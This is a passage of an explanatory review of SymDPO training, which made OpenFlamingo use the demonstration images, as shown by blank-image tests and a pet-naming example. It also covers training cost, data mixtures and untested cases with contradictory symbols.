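These tests provide little evidence about how models handle definitions, because they use words in their ordinary sense and, as with VQAv2, often don't require the demonstrations. A more informative test replaces the pictures in the demonstrations with blank ones. Before SymDPO training, OpenFlamingo did at least as well with blank pictures as with real ones. After training, its scores dropped significantly without the real pictures, so it had started to use them. Jia and colleagues also give a naming example, in which the demonstrations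 introduce a dog called "Cheems" and a cat called "Duanwu", and the prompt then shows the dog and asks for its name. OpenFlamingo answered "Duanwu" before training and "Cheems" after it. One example can't show how often this works, but a larger set of such questions would test definitions much more directly than the standard benchmarks do.

The training needed only 10,000 examples and about an hour on eight graphics processors, but it requires access to the model's weights. Too many arbitrary labels can also hurt performance. A mixture with 70% symbolic data gave the best results overall, although results on OK-VQA were best with 100%. When Jia and colleagues instead used a version of symbol tuning, which trains the model only to produce the preferred answer, the gains were disappointing and caption scores fell.

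Later training methods have produced larger gains on tasks that depend on the pictures in the demonstrations, such as the rule-finding puzzles that Li, Jiang and colleagues used with a small Qwen model. But neither that study nor *SymDPO* tested symbols whose new meaning contradicts a familiar one. Instruction training helped PaLM with meaningless labels but not with flipped ones, so success with neutral labels may not carry over to contradictory symbols. A model trained on strings like "rhondda" would need a separate test with symbols such as a plus sign that means "remove".
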